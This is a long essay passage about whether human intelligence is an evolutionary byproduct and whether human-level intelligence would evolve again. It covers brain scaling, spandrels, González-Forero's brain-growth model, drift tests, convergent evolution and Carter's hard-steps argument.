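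The available counts fit the claim only loosely. Humans have 86 billion neurons and the minke whale 57 billion, both below the proposed range, while the elephant is well above it. Nobody has used the same method on the largest whale brains. The equations that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give for hoofed mammals and for non-primates generally predict roughly 75 to 110 billion neurons for a sperm whale's 8 kg brain. The minke whale had about one and a half times as many neurons as predicted, so a sperm whale could well fall within Cannell's range.

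Even a good match would not mean much, because all three animals have most of their neurons in the cerebellum, and their cortical counts differ widely. If there were a general limit on what networks of neurons can do, one lineage should not stop at 3 billion cortical neurons while another reaches 16 billion.

Hominins don't clearly show a peak and decline either. Primate scaling rules give an estimate of 76 to 90 billion neurons for Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, about the same as for modern humans. Cannell, by contrast, guessed that Neanderthals had perhaps twice as many neurons as modern humans.

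Cannell is probably right that energy isn't what keeps whales from evolving larger brains. At 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, a brain with a trillion neurons would use about 6,000 kilocalories a day. If an orca eats 50 times as much as a human, that is only about 6% of its food. But this doesn't show that extra neurons would stop improving thought in any animal. A filter-feeding whale may have little use for abilities that would greatly help an animal with hands, tools and language.

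## Human intelligence as a byproduct of evolution

Larger brains use more energy, so biologists usually assume that human ancestors evolved them because greater intelligence was worth the cost. People who call human intelligence a byproduct of selection for something else may mean any of these claims:

- Brain growth itself was a side effect. Selection favoured some other trait, and larger brains came with it. The neuroscientist Barbara Finlay and colleagues suggested this because brain regions tend to grow together. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, gives the most detailed version, a mathematical model.
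- Selection favoured larger brains for particular tasks, and general reasoning was a side effect. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that primates evolved their intellect mainly for dealing with one another. The neuroscientist William Calvin later proposed that accurate throwing had enlarged the human brain.
- Selection favoured general reasoning too, and only late abilities such as reading and mathematics were side effects. This idea goes back to a dispute in 1870 between Alfred Russel Wallace and other supporters of natural selection.

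Hardly anyone disputes the claim about late abilities. The claim about brain growth is far more controversial and would be the most surprising if true.

### Wallace's problem and Darwin's answer

Wallace discovered natural selection independently of Darwin but came to think that it could not explain the human brain. In 1870 Wallace, in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*, argued roughly as follows:

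1. Natural selection makes an animal only slightly better than its competitors. It cannot prepare an organ for future use.
2. Brain size is one of the main things that determine mental power.
3. Prehistoric people and living hunter-gatherers have brains nearly as large as those of Europeans. On a scale that put apes at 10, Wallace put hunter-gatherers at 26 and Europeans at 32.
4. Hunter-gatherers need to think hardly more than animals do, and have no use for geometry or abstract ideas of number.
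5. Their brains are therefore far better than they need, and natural selection could not have produced them.

Wallace concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution, much as breeders had guided the evolution of the dray-horse.

The fourth step is wrong, because hunter-gatherers' way of life takes planning, toolmaking, language and a detailed knowledge of plants and animals. Wallace, who ranked peoples by race as many Europeans then did, claimed that hunter-gatherers were no more ingenious at catching game than a jaguar. Darwin answered him in *The Descent of Man* (1871), in the chapter *On the Development of the Intellectual and Moral Faculties*. He argued that people who invented better weapons and traps would have raised more children, and that tribes with many such people would have replaced others. He also stressed imitation, because one person's invention could benefit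 everyone who copied it.

Wallace's own comparison suggests that the brain did not have to evolve specially for mathematics. He thought a good mathematician was more than a thousand times as capable as someone who could count only to five, although their brains might differ in size by at most a sixth. If so, training and culture must explain nearly all of the difference.

Early humans had no use for geometry, so selection can't have favoured a talent for it directly. The view that abilities that appeared late are byproducts began as a defence of natural selection. In *Limits of Natural Selection*, an 1870 review of Wallace's book, the American philosopher Chauncey Wright suggested that a brain's abilities beyond its owner's needs may be incidental to its useful ones. Darwin similarly suspected that abstract thought was an incidental result of other advanced faculties and of language.

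Reading is a clear example of a byproduct. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people's ancestors could not read. Yet nearly any child can learn to, so reading must depend on abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as recognising shapes and understanding speech. Those abilities need not be byproducts themselves, because selection could have favoured general intelligence for millions of years before anyone used it to read.

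### Spandrels and exaptations

Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin introduced the best-known name for evolutionary byproducts, "spandrels", in 1979. In architecture, spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that form between rounded arches when they support a dome. Artists decorated the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice so well that a visitor might think the arches were built to frame them. Gould and Lewontin warned biologists against the same mistake, because a trait that now looks designed for a purpose may exist because of how a body develops.

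A spandrel can still be useful. In 1982 Gould and the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for a useful trait that selection did not originally shape for its current use. Feathers, the standard example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly. An exaptation can start as an adaptation for something else or as a spandrel. Gould later argued that the human brain must have many more side effects than original purposes, because an organ that complex can do things that played no part in its evolution.

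That makes byproducts likely, but it does not show which traits are byproducts. Von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Is the human chin a spandrel?*, show how biologists can test whether a particular trait is one. They took 46 measurements from each of 532 skulls with their lower jaws, representing 15 kinds of ape, including humans. They first compared the change along each branch of the family tree with the change expected from genetic drift (random change in which genes get passed on). Drift should give a score of about 46 on average, but the human branch scored 120, so selection had probably acted on it.

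The team then estimated which measurements selection had acted on directly. Measurements tend to change together, so a trait can change because selection acts on other traits, even if selection on the trait itself favours the opposite direction. Of nine measurements related to the chin, three showed direct selection, three showed no significant selection, and three had changed against the direction selection favoured. The team concluded that the chin is largely a byproduct of changes elsewhere in the skull, including smaller front teeth.

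The same analysis found direct selection for a wider braincase, which counts against the claim that brain growth was a side effect. However, the method can detect selection only on traits that the researchers measured. If selection had favoured a trait outside the skull that also enlarged the brain, the analysis could still have shown direct selection on the braincase.

### The linked growth of brain regions

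In 1995 Finlay and Richard Darlington gave a reason to think brain growth could be a side effect. They compared the sizes of brain regions in 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores (small mammals such as shrews). They could predict the size of each region fairly accurately from the size of the whole brain, except for the regions that process smell. The neocortex grew the most as brains got larger.

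They explained this by the order in which regions develop. In an embryo, precursor cells divide repeatedly before they turn into neurons. Regions that form late develop from precursors that have had longer to multiply. If evolution lengthens the whole schedule, the late regions grow the most, and the neocortex is one of the last to form. Selection for almost any mental ability might then enlarge nearly the whole brain. The large human cortex could result from selection for a function that depends mainly on some other region.

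But regions could also grow together because they work together, which is the explanation DeCasien, Barton and Higham favour in *Understanding the human brain* (2022). If seeing and grasping an object uses several connected regions, selection for better grasping could enlarge all of them, without development forcing them to grow together. They also argue that an increase in brain size involves different regions in different lineages, so its effects on cognition differ too.

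Brain regions tend to grow together, but elephants and whales have far more neurons in the cerebellum for each cortical neuron than most mammals do. Evolution can evidently enlarge one region much more than another, which makes it hard to argue that human ancestors had no way to improve one ability without a much larger cortex.

Another objection is that brain tissue uses a lot of energy. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) reports that most of the researchers who commented on Finlay's suggestion rejected it because a trait that is so complex and useful, and needs so much energy, seemed unlikely to be a spandrel. This is partly intuition, but there is a good reason for it. If most of the human brain brought no benefit, people with slightly smaller brains should have saved energy and had more children, and the excess should have disappeared unless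 development made that impossible.

### The 2024 model of brain growth

González-Forero's model shows how human-sized brains could evolve without what he calls direct selection for brain size. It follows a population of females that reproduce by cloning and have rare mutations with small effects. Each female has three kinds of tissue: brain, ovarian follicles that are nearly ready to release an egg, and the rest of the body. The model works like this:

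1. A female's body size and skills determine how much energy she has.
2. Her genes determine how she divides the energy available for growth among the three tissues at each age.
3. Her brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills, which help her get more energy.
4. Her fertility is proportional to the mass of her follicles. Her chance of surviving from one age to the next is fixed, however skilled she is.

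She gets energy by working alone, cooperating with a partner, competing with another individual, or joining a partner to compete with another pair. The share of each activity stays the same throughout her life.

Only follicles affect reproduction directly, so the model has no direct selection for brain size or skill. The brain evolves according to this equation:

rate of change in brain size = m × Σ (C_j × S_j)

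Here m is the supply of mutations, and Σ sums over every age j. S_j is the strength of selection for more follicles at age j. C_j measures how much mutations that enlarge the brain also increase the number of follicles at that age. If C_j is zero at every age, brain size does not evolve.

At the start, C_j is negative for young ages and slightly positive for older ones. This makes sense if a growing brain takes energy away from early reproduction but the skills it acquires help later. Brains grow in the model because the later gain outweighs the early loss.

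Under conditions chosen for modern humans, adult brain mass in the model rises from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg. Females get 60% of their energy alone, 30% by cooperating and 10% by competing in pairs, and skilled individuals continue to benefit from learning more. González-Forero suggests that culture could provide these continued benefits, because people can keep learning from knowledge that others have accumulated. With changes to the mix of activities, the benefits of learning and the way partners' skills combine, the model also reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of five other *Homo* species and, less accurately, those of *Australopithecus afarensis*.

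### How much the model explains

The model's close match with adult sizes is not surprising, because researchers adjusted three parameters to fit just two measurements for each species, adult brain size and adult body size. These three parameters describe the mix of activities. Of the model's other 23 parameters, researchers estimated 12 from data and set five by hand to make growth in the model resemble growth in real people.

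The timing of brain growth is a better test. In the model, modern humans reach adult brain size after the age of 12, and brain scans suggest that the human brain reaches its maximum volume at about 12. *Homo habilis* reaches adult brain size at 2 or 3 in the model, which is plausible because chimpanzee brains stop growing between 2 and 5. But the parameters that researchers tuned by hand also affect growth, so this test is less independent too.

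The model often reaches adult brain sizes by an unrealistic evolutionary route. *Homo habilis* brains swing between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before they settle, which González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call unlikely. *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its final brain size within about 1.1 million years, much faster than fossils suggest. For modern humans, the model gives a late decrease of about 20 g about 180,000 years ago, whereas researchers who think human brains have shrunk place the change within the last 10,000 years. Others doubt that human brains shrank at all, and UNLV's *No, Human Brain Did Not Shrink 3,000 Years Ago* describes their challenge to one such claim.

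The biggest problem is what "byproduct" means. In the model, larger brains produce skills that bring in energy, which supports reproduction. Most biologists would describe that as selection for larger brains. González-Forero calls it total selection, which includes indirect effects, and uses "direct selection" only for traits that affect survival or fertility without an intermediate step. By that standard, better eyesight would also be a byproduct in this model if its only benefit was helping a female find food.

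The lack of direct selection for brain size therefore follows from the assumptions that skill doesn't affect survival and that fertility depends only on follicles. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that this is "perhaps trivial in hindsight". They also treat the model as evidence against the intuition that a useful trait that takes a lot of energy is unlikely to be a spandrel. But in the model the brain makes up for the energy it uses by bringing in more, as someone with that intuition would expect.

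One result goes beyond the definition. By the time brains in the model reach modern size, total selection has turned slightly against them, so somewhat smaller brains would increase reproduction. Smaller brains still don't evolve, because genes in the model control how much energy goes into growth at each age, not brain size itself. If real development works this way, human brains could be slightly larger than is best for reproduction. This is a much smaller claim than saying that brain size tripled as a side effect.

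González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also cite studies that found overlaps between genes active in the brain and genes active in reproductive organs. These overlaps are weak evidence for the model, because many genes are active in several tissues. The model requires that mutations that enlarge the brain also increase fertility later in life, and an overlap in activity doesn't show that they do.

González-Forero writes that the model illustrates why human brain size could have evolved, but does not show why it did. KLI, the Austrian research institute where he works, adds that confirming the byproduct explanation would at least require comparing it with models in which selection favours cognition. A useful first step would be a version of the model in which skilled individuals survive better, for example by avoiding predators. If that version matched the fossils equally well, the present model's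 fit would be no reason to prefer the byproduct explanation.

### Selection or chance

Brain size could also have changed through genetic drift, with no selection for intelligence or anything linked to it. In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, Hubbe and Harvati (2026) compared 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls with the predictions of six models of evolution, including drift, steady selection in one direction, selection that keeps a trait the same, and short bursts of change.

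For the main change in braincase shape leading to modern humans, drift received 96% of the statistical support and steady directional selection less than 4%. For braincase size, a model with no lasting trend received 84%. Hubbe and Harvati conclude that gradual directional selection probably played a limited role. They suggest that brains grew when something such as cooking or better access to meat relaxed earlier limits.

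The result for size shows that the test is weak. Brain volume roughly doubled between *Homo habilis* and modern humans, so a model with no lasting trend should not fit well. The human lineage had only six steps, and the statistical method penalises complicated models, so the test could easily miss real selection. Removing the earliest skulls from the Neanderthal lineage also shifted the result towards bursts of change or selection towards an optimum. The University of Tübingen's *Larger Brain, Smaller Face* (2026) states that the study gives no evidence that natural selection was insignificant in human evolution.

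A direct calculation makes drift look unlikely. *Evolving a Field* (2026) uses a formula for how much a trait should vary under drift alone:

variance = e × t / N

Here e measures heritable variation in brain size, t is the number of generations and N is the effective size of the breeding population. With e = 0.009, t = 74,000 and N = 5,000, the variance is 0.133, so the standard deviation is about 0.36 on a natural logarithmic scale. The paper puts the observed growth 3.4 standard deviations from what drift would produce, or 2.1 in another model that allows for new mutations.

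The larger figure may be too high. Brain volume grew from about 620 cubic centimetres in *Homo habilis* to 1,350 in modern humans, a difference of 0.78 on the logarithmic scale. With a standard deviation of 0.36, that is only about 2.1 standard deviations. Drift would still produce a change that large, in either direction, only about 3% of the time.

Selection that was very weak on average could have enlarged the human brain over two million years. *Evolving a Field* estimates its long-term average strength at 0.01 per generation, compared with an average of about 0.3 in studies of wild animals. The estimate over single generations is 1.67, but that includes many changes back and forth. These estimates don't show whether larger brains were useful themselves or were correlated with something else that was.

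Püschel et al. (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, add that most of the growth in brain size happened within species, and that it accelerated. This fits continued selection better than long periods without change, but again does not show what selection favoured.

### Accounts in which selection favoured intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) argues that human ancestors evolved to fill a "cognitive niche", a term from John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Prey animals and edible plants evolve their defences over many generations, but people can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime. Know-how is worth more when people can share it through language, and sharing works better when they cooperate. Pinker thinks these three abilities reinforced one another. He argues that people later used them for abstract thought by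 applying concepts such as space and force to new subjects. He therefore treats higher mathematics as a side effect of intelligence, which he considers an adaptation.

Others think social life mattered most. In the 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared the ratio of neocortex size to the size of the rest of the brain across primates. According to Stout (2018), in *History or Science*, this ratio rose with group size but was unrelated to how much fruit a species ate or how far it ranged. This convinced many sceptics that keeping track of relationships had favoured larger brains, but later studies have not consistently supported the result. In 2017 DeCasien and colleagues found that diet, but not social life, predicted primate brain size, while Grabowski and colleagues found in 2023 that both mattered.

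As with whales, a correlation doesn't show whether social life or large brains came first. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to avoid this problem with an earlier version of the brain model. In that model, cooperation made brains smaller because individuals could rely on their partners' skills. Competition started arms races, but the resulting brains needed too much energy to remain at human size. This is evidence against a purely social explanation only if the model is realistic. The model includes only the energy gained through social skill, and leaves out other benefits such as protection by allies or a better choice of mates.

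The psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed in 2000 that human ancestors chose partners partly for their wit, creativity and skill with language. Intelligence could then have evolved through sexual selection, somewhat like a peacock's tail. Sexual selection often produces large differences between the sexes, but men and women have very similar average intelligence. Miller replies that both sexes were choosy. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because people could also have preferred intelligent partners for practical reasons, such as their ability to provide food.

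In the cultural account, learning from others matters more than working things out alone. Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution, argues that no individual could invent most of the techniques that foragers depend on. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from others and understanding their intentions. This suggests that human children first surpass chimpanzees in social learning. It doesn't rule out better general reasoning in adults, because the children's brains were still developing.

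Cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on the last, came too late to start the growth in human brain volume, though it could have helped to sustain it. Analyses of stone tools suggest that this kind of culture arose in the Middle Pleistocene, which began about 770,000 years ago. By then brain volume had more than doubled since *Australopithecus afarensis*. Simpler forms of social learning may have mattered earlier.

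These accounts are compatible, and several benefits probably combined. Better thinking helps animals find food, deal with others and learn from them, and each of these benefits can help offset the disadvantages of a larger brain. Brain growth as a whole is therefore unlikely to have been a side effect. The case of general reasoning is less clear. Selection for social skill alone might have produced it as a side effect, but toolmaking and hunting also benefit from reasoning about causes, so selection probably favoured it directly as well.

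### Whether a byproduct has to be rare

Even if human intelligence is a byproduct of evolution, it was not necessarily an unlikely accident, because a side effect can be common if its cause is common. Blood is red because of the iron compound in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Nearly all vertebrates have red blood, although the colour is only a side effect of selection for carrying oxygen. Even a trait that selection favours directly can be rare. An elephant's trunk is extremely useful to it, but no other living animal has one like it.

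For a side effect, two probabilities matter:

chance of the trait = chance of the cause × chance that the cause produces the trait

Knowing that a trait is a byproduct doesn't tell us how common its cause is or how often that cause produces the trait. If 80% of lineages have the cause and 90% of those develop the trait, 72% of lineages will have it. If only one in a thousand lineages with the cause develops the trait, it will be rare however common the cause is.

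In González-Forero's model, large human brains result from selection for fertility, which every species experiences. But this selection leads to large brains only when learning remains worthwhile for skilled individuals and finding food is hard enough to reward skill. Even under the conditions that give modern humans their brain size, a population descended from ancestors with small bodies can end up with no brain at all. This is biologically absurd, but it shows how strongly the outcome depends on history within the model. Human intelligence would be contingent because these conditions rarely occur together, and it would be equally contingent if selection acted directly on brain size.

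If general reasoning is a side effect of brains that evolved for social life, its cause is again common. Whales, crows and many nonhuman primates have complex social lives, but none has reached human-level reasoning. Either social life seldom produces such reasoning, or something else is also necessary. The same conclusion would follow if whales evolved large brains to keep warm, since large brains would then have become common among whales without producing human-level intelligence.

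The link looks much stronger for abilities that appeared late in human history. People in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica independently developed writing, arithmetic and astronomy. Once a species has human language and cumulative culture, such abilities may be quite likely to follow, even though selection never favoured them. These cases don't help estimate how often a species would acquire language and culture in the first place, because all of these people inherited the same kind of brain.

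The byproduct view of late abilities is a bigger problem for the claim that evolution would go beyond the human level. If mathematical and scientific talent was a side effect of more practical abilities, evolution might have no particular tendency to increase it further. A lineage could therefore be quite likely to reach human-level scientific ability while facing little selection pressure to exceed it.

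## Whether human-level intelligence would evolve again

Biologists know of only one lineage that has reached human-level intelligence. This single case doesn't show whether the outcome was likely or very lucky, so they look for indirect evidence in the fossil record, in animals that evolved separately from our ancestors, and in how late humans appeared in Earth's history.

### Replaying the tape of life

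Gould based his argument on the Burgess Shale, a deposit of animal fossils about 500 million years old in western Canada. Some of the animals look like nothing alive today, and London Review of Books' *Improbable Destinies* describes one with five eyes and a long, clawed hose on the front of its head. Most of these body plans died out. Gould thought the survivors might simply have been lucky, not better built as the traditional explanation held. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the tape of life to that time and replaying it. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* quotes what he expected from a million replays: "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again."

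Conway Morris, who studied the same fossils, thinks evolution has far fewer options, and in a 2010 paper he calls it "remarkably predictable". *Ecology drives the degree of convergence* explains his view by comparing evolution to a drop of water, which gravity pulls along the easiest path to the ocean. In this view, living things face a limited set of problems, each with a limited number of workable solutions. Sabre-toothed predators, for example, evolved among both marsupials and placental mammals. Genetic evidence gives this view some support. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, reports that when separate species evolve similar traits, the mutations responsible are often in the same genes.

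The two men could both be right, because an ability could evolve again in a different species. Extinct species do not evolve again, so Gould's doubt about *Homo sapiens* is easy to accept. But he also made the stronger claim that a replay of evolution would almost certainly not produce anything like human intelligence, and convergence could be evidence against that.

The astronomer Carl Sagan's practical test for human-level intelligence was the ability to build and operate a radio telescope. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, quotes Sagan's argument that there may be many routes to this ability, each unlikely, but with a substantial combined chance. The arithmetic is sound, since 100 independent routes with a 1% chance each would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, but nobody knows how many routes there are.

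The biologist Ernst Mayr replied to Sagan that if being smart were generally better, more lineages would have become smart. Among more than 28 major groups of animals, Mayr found that only the chordates (which include all vertebrates) had clearly evolved intelligence, though cephalopods such as octopuses possibly had too. Sagan answered that bacteria did evolve intelligence, since they are our ancestors. As Lineweaver notes, this misses Mayr's point. Many other bacterial lineages have evolved for about three billion years since they separated from ours and are still bacteria.

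### Whether brains tend to grow over time

Frank Drake, who began the first radio search for alien civilisations in 1960, told Lineweaver that the fossil record shows brains growing steadily in all kinds of animals. The main evidence was a graph by Jerison, the neuroscientist who proposed EQ. It shows relative brain size in several groups of vertebrates over 200 million years, and the line leading to humans rises to the top.

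Lineweaver objects that Jerison chose a trait in which humans are extreme and then traced it back through our ancestors. Any extreme trait traced this way will seem to show a trend. Lineweaver illustrates this with a similar graph of a "nasalization quotient", the length of an animal's nose relative to its body. The line leading to elephants climbs, but that doesn't show that evolution tends towards trunks. Without the human line, most of the lines in Jerison's graph are roughly flat. The exceptions are birds, dolphins, and a combined group of carnivores and hoofed mammals.

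The largest brains can also get larger without any general tendency for brains to grow. Animals began with almost no brain, so there was more room for increases than for decreases. If brains in 1,000 lineages had equal chances of growing by 10% or shrinking by the same factor at each of 100 steps, the largest brain would end up about 20 times its original size, although the typical brain would not have changed.

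Relative brain size rose persistently in primates, carnivores and rodents, though in no other order of mammals, so real brains have not simply drifted. Venditti and colleagues found that brain mass increased along more than 80% of the branches of the primate family tree, while body mass increased along fewer than 65%. Among carnivores, according to *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, relative brain size increased little over the whole history of the cat family but at an accelerating rate in the dog family.

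Fossils from just after the dinosaurs died out fit poorly with Drake's view that mass extinctions might even speed up the growth of intelligence by favouring animals with better brains. *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues, 2022) combined earlier data with 34 new scans of mammal skulls from the Paleocene (66 to 56 million years ago) and the Eocene that followed. Brains grew after the extinction, but bodies grew faster, so relative brain size fell. It rose only in the Eocene, when several groups, including early primates, carnivores, rodents and hoofed mammals, independently evolved larger brains for their size. The researchers think this happened because competition had increased as ecosystems filled up.

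A more recent wave of extinctions fits Drake's view better. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared 291 living species with 50 that died out during or after the last ice ages. The survivors' brains were 53% larger on average after the team allowed for other differences. However, human hunting may have caused many of these extinctions, and animals that survive hunting would not necessarily survive the aftermath of an asteroid impact.

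Very large brains have also evolved more than once. *Brain evolution in Proboscidea (Mammalia, Afrotheria) across the Cenozoic* (Benoit, Legendre and colleagues, 2019) reports that brains of more than 700 g occur mainly in three groups of mammals. Whales passed this mark about 32 million years ago and human ancestors about 1.8 million years ago. In the elephant lineage, relative brain size grew in two bursts, about 26 and 20 million years ago, and then changed much less.

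One of its later members shows how misleading relative brain size can be. A dwarf elephant that lived on Sicily had an EQ of 4.81, compared with 0.9 to 2.2 for African elephants on the same scale. It descended from a much larger species, and its body had shrunk far more than its brain. Its brain weighed about 1,650 g, about a third as much as the larger species' brain.

Larger brains have evolved often enough that our ancestors' brain growth was not a freak event. But most lineages show no lasting trend toward larger brains, and most of those that do have stopped far below the human level.

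### Isolated continents and the example of whales

Continental drift created something like Gould's experiment by isolating New Zealand, Madagascar, India and South America, each for a long time and in some cases for tens of millions of years. None of them produced human-like intelligence or moved towards it, and Lineweaver argues that some should have if evolution tended in that direction.

This is good evidence against a strong form of inevitability, but not against a moderate chance that human-level intelligence would evolve. If each of six isolated land masses had a 50% chance of producing it, the chance that none would is less than 2%. If each had a 10% chance, the chance that none would is 53%. The actual land masses were also smaller than Africa and Eurasia and started with fewer kinds of animals, so their chances may have been worse than average.

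New Zealand, though isolated, has the kea, a parrot with more neurons in its pallium than a capuchin monkey has in its cortex. The ancestors of South America's monkeys and of its capybaras and guinea pigs arrived from Africa at roughly the same time. The Natural History Museum, describing the study by Smaers and colleagues, reports that the monkeys went through several shifts in brain and body size, while the relationship between brain and body size stayed the same in the rodents. Both groups evolved on the same continent for about the same time, which suggests that the kind of brain a lineage starts with matters a great deal. Madagascar is harder for defenders of inevitability to explain, because lemurs are primates and have lived there for tens of millions of years without evolving brains like an ape's.

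The usual reply to Lineweaver is that whales and dolphins evolved large brains in the sea, independently of humans. Nobody doubts that they did, but the timing is less certain than it once seemed. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, found that earlier studies had estimated body size inconsistently, which distorted the apparent jump in relative brain size when modern whales appeared.

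Lineweaver answers that whales and humans were never fully independent. Their last common ancestor, which lived at least 85 million years ago, already had a head, a small brain and the genes that control how a brain grows. Two lineages that inherit these genes may well change the same ones. He makes a similar argument about eyes, since the animals that evolved them independently had been separate for only about 500 million years, after sharing some 3.5 billion years of history. He adds that heads seem to have evolved only once, so anything that needs a head may be rarer than convergence among animals suggests.

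Whether this is a good answer depends on when and where evolution restarts. Life on another planet would not have inherited our ancestors' genes, so dolphins are weak evidence about what would evolve there. They would be relevant if evolution restarted on Earth 85 million years ago, because early mammals would still have those genes. Octopuses are relevant to an even earlier restart. They also solve problems and use tools, even though their lineage separated from ours about 600 million years ago and our last common ancestor was probably a tiny worm.

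Dolphins and octopuses are evidence only that evolution can repeat part of the path to human-level intelligence. Lineweaver notes that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope. They may lack the intelligence, or they may have it but be unable to use it that way because they have no hands and can't light a fire underwater. In either case, evolving a large brain again would not be enough to repeat what happened to humans.

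### Carter's argument from timing

The observation selection effect makes our existence almost useless for estimating how likely intelligence was to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that we can learn more from when humans evolved, because our existence guarantees that they evolved but doesn't determine the date.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, set out his reasoning. Earth is about 5 billion years old in round numbers, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in total. Carter compared the Sun's lifetime with the unknown average time that evolution would need to produce intelligent observers if it had no deadline:

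1. If evolution usually needs much less time than the Sun allows, we should probably have appeared much earlier.
2. If it needs about as much time as the Sun allows, two unrelated processes happen to take equally long. This is possible, but would be a coincidence.
3. If it usually needs much more time, most planets never produce observers. On the few that do, observers have to appear before the deadline, and will often appear a good part of the way through.

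Carter chose the third explanation. He inferred that our evolution included one or two "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the time available. Easy steps hardly affect the calculation, since they happen quickly once they become possible.

The argument is weak at the start, because the first possibility fails only if nothing slowed evolution down. Something in the environment could have delayed an otherwise likely process by billions of years.

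### How the hard-steps model works

The model assumes that *n* hard steps must happen in order, each with a very small and constant chance of happening per year. The chance that all of them happen within a time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t^n*. With four steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is about 16 times as likely to complete them, so most planets that complete the steps do so late in their habitable period.

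Now consider only the planets where all the steps happen within the habitable window, *T*. The steps then fall at random within the window, like *n* darts that land at random points along a line. The darts cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, and the pieces have the same average length. So:

expected time of step *m* = *m* × *T* / (*n* + 1)

expected gap after the last step = *T* / (*n* + 1)

On planets where all the steps happen in time, the average gap between steps doesn't depend on how hard each step is, as long as all of them are hard. On those planets, a step that would normally take 100 billion years takes the same average time as one that would normally take 100 trillion.

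Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, applies this to Earth. Researchers now expect the warming Sun to end complex life long before the Sun itself dies, so he uses a window of about 5.7 billion years instead of 10 billion:

1. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through, after 0.8 × 5.7, or about 4.6 billion years.
2. That leaves a gap of about 1.1 billion years.
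3. If *T* / (*n* + 1) is 1.1 billion years, then *n* + 1 is about 5, so the best estimate is four hard steps.

The model also predicts when the earlier steps should have happened. Watson and Tim Lenton once proposed four candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), and humans. The dates compare as follows:

| Step | Expected date | Geological evidence |
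|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.4 billion years ago | 4.3 to 3.5 billion years ago |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | 2.3 billion years ago | at least 2.45 billion years ago, perhaps before 2.9 billion |
| Eukaryotes | 1.1 billion years ago | by about 1.7 billion years ago |
| Humans | now | now |

The fit looks reasonable, but the model is hard to contradict because the standard deviation for each of the first three dates is about a billion years. Almost any well-spread series of events would fit.

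Our own date is also weak evidence for any particular number of steps. With four hard steps, observers are only about twice as likely to appear at the 80% mark as with one. The estimate also depends on how much longer the biosphere, or at least its land plants, will survive. Mills and colleagues give a range of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, which implies four or five steps at the low end and two or three at the high end. Carter later considered a larger number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

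Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), used the dates of several evolutionary transitions in a statistical model and concluded that such transitions would normally take longer than Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Lineweaver explains their reasoning in *A Lonely Universe* (Inference, 2022) with a crow that has 50 minutes to solve a series of puzzles of unknown difficulty. If the crow solves the first puzzle quickly and the last after 40 minutes, the first was probably easy and the last probably hard. On this 50-minute scale, human-like intelligence appeared about a second ago.

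Lineweaver agrees that such intelligence is rare, but doubts that this method can show it. The calculation assumes that intelligent life elsewhere must go through the same transitions as our ancestors. He compares this to using the date of a change in English pronunciation to predict when the same change will happen on other planets. He also reports that the conclusion fails if life began twice on Earth, or if it began within about 10 million years after the planet became habitable.

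### Whether the steps had to wait for the environment

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. They suggest that humans appeared late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for them, with each change in the environment making new kinds of life possible. Early Earth, for example, had almost no oxygen in its atmosphere, so animals could not have evolved then, regardless of luck.

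They also need to explain why each candidate step seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking the steps improbable. They give several possible explanations:

- **Lost evidence.** A lineage may have evolved the same thing and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Biologists long thought that complex cells had turned bacteria into permanent light-harvesting structures only once, more than a billion years ago. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years ago, we would probably never have found out.
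- **Competition.** The first lineage to evolve an ability may use up the opportunity. Any later lineage starts out worse at it and loses to the established one.
- **Changed conditions.** An innovation can destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise. Life probably began without oxygen in the air, and then filled the air with oxygen.

They suggest that human-like intelligence might have evolved more than once among our close relatives, and that modern humans might have driven the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether humans did this to the Neanderthals. Even if humans did, Neanderthals inherited their large brains from an ancestor they shared with us, so their case would be weak evidence of how often a small-brained lineage evolves similar intelligence.

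Competition could also weaken the argument from isolated continents. The first species with advanced technology would probably spread around the world and might stop any other from developing it. This would explain why there is no second such species today, but not why none appeared earlier.

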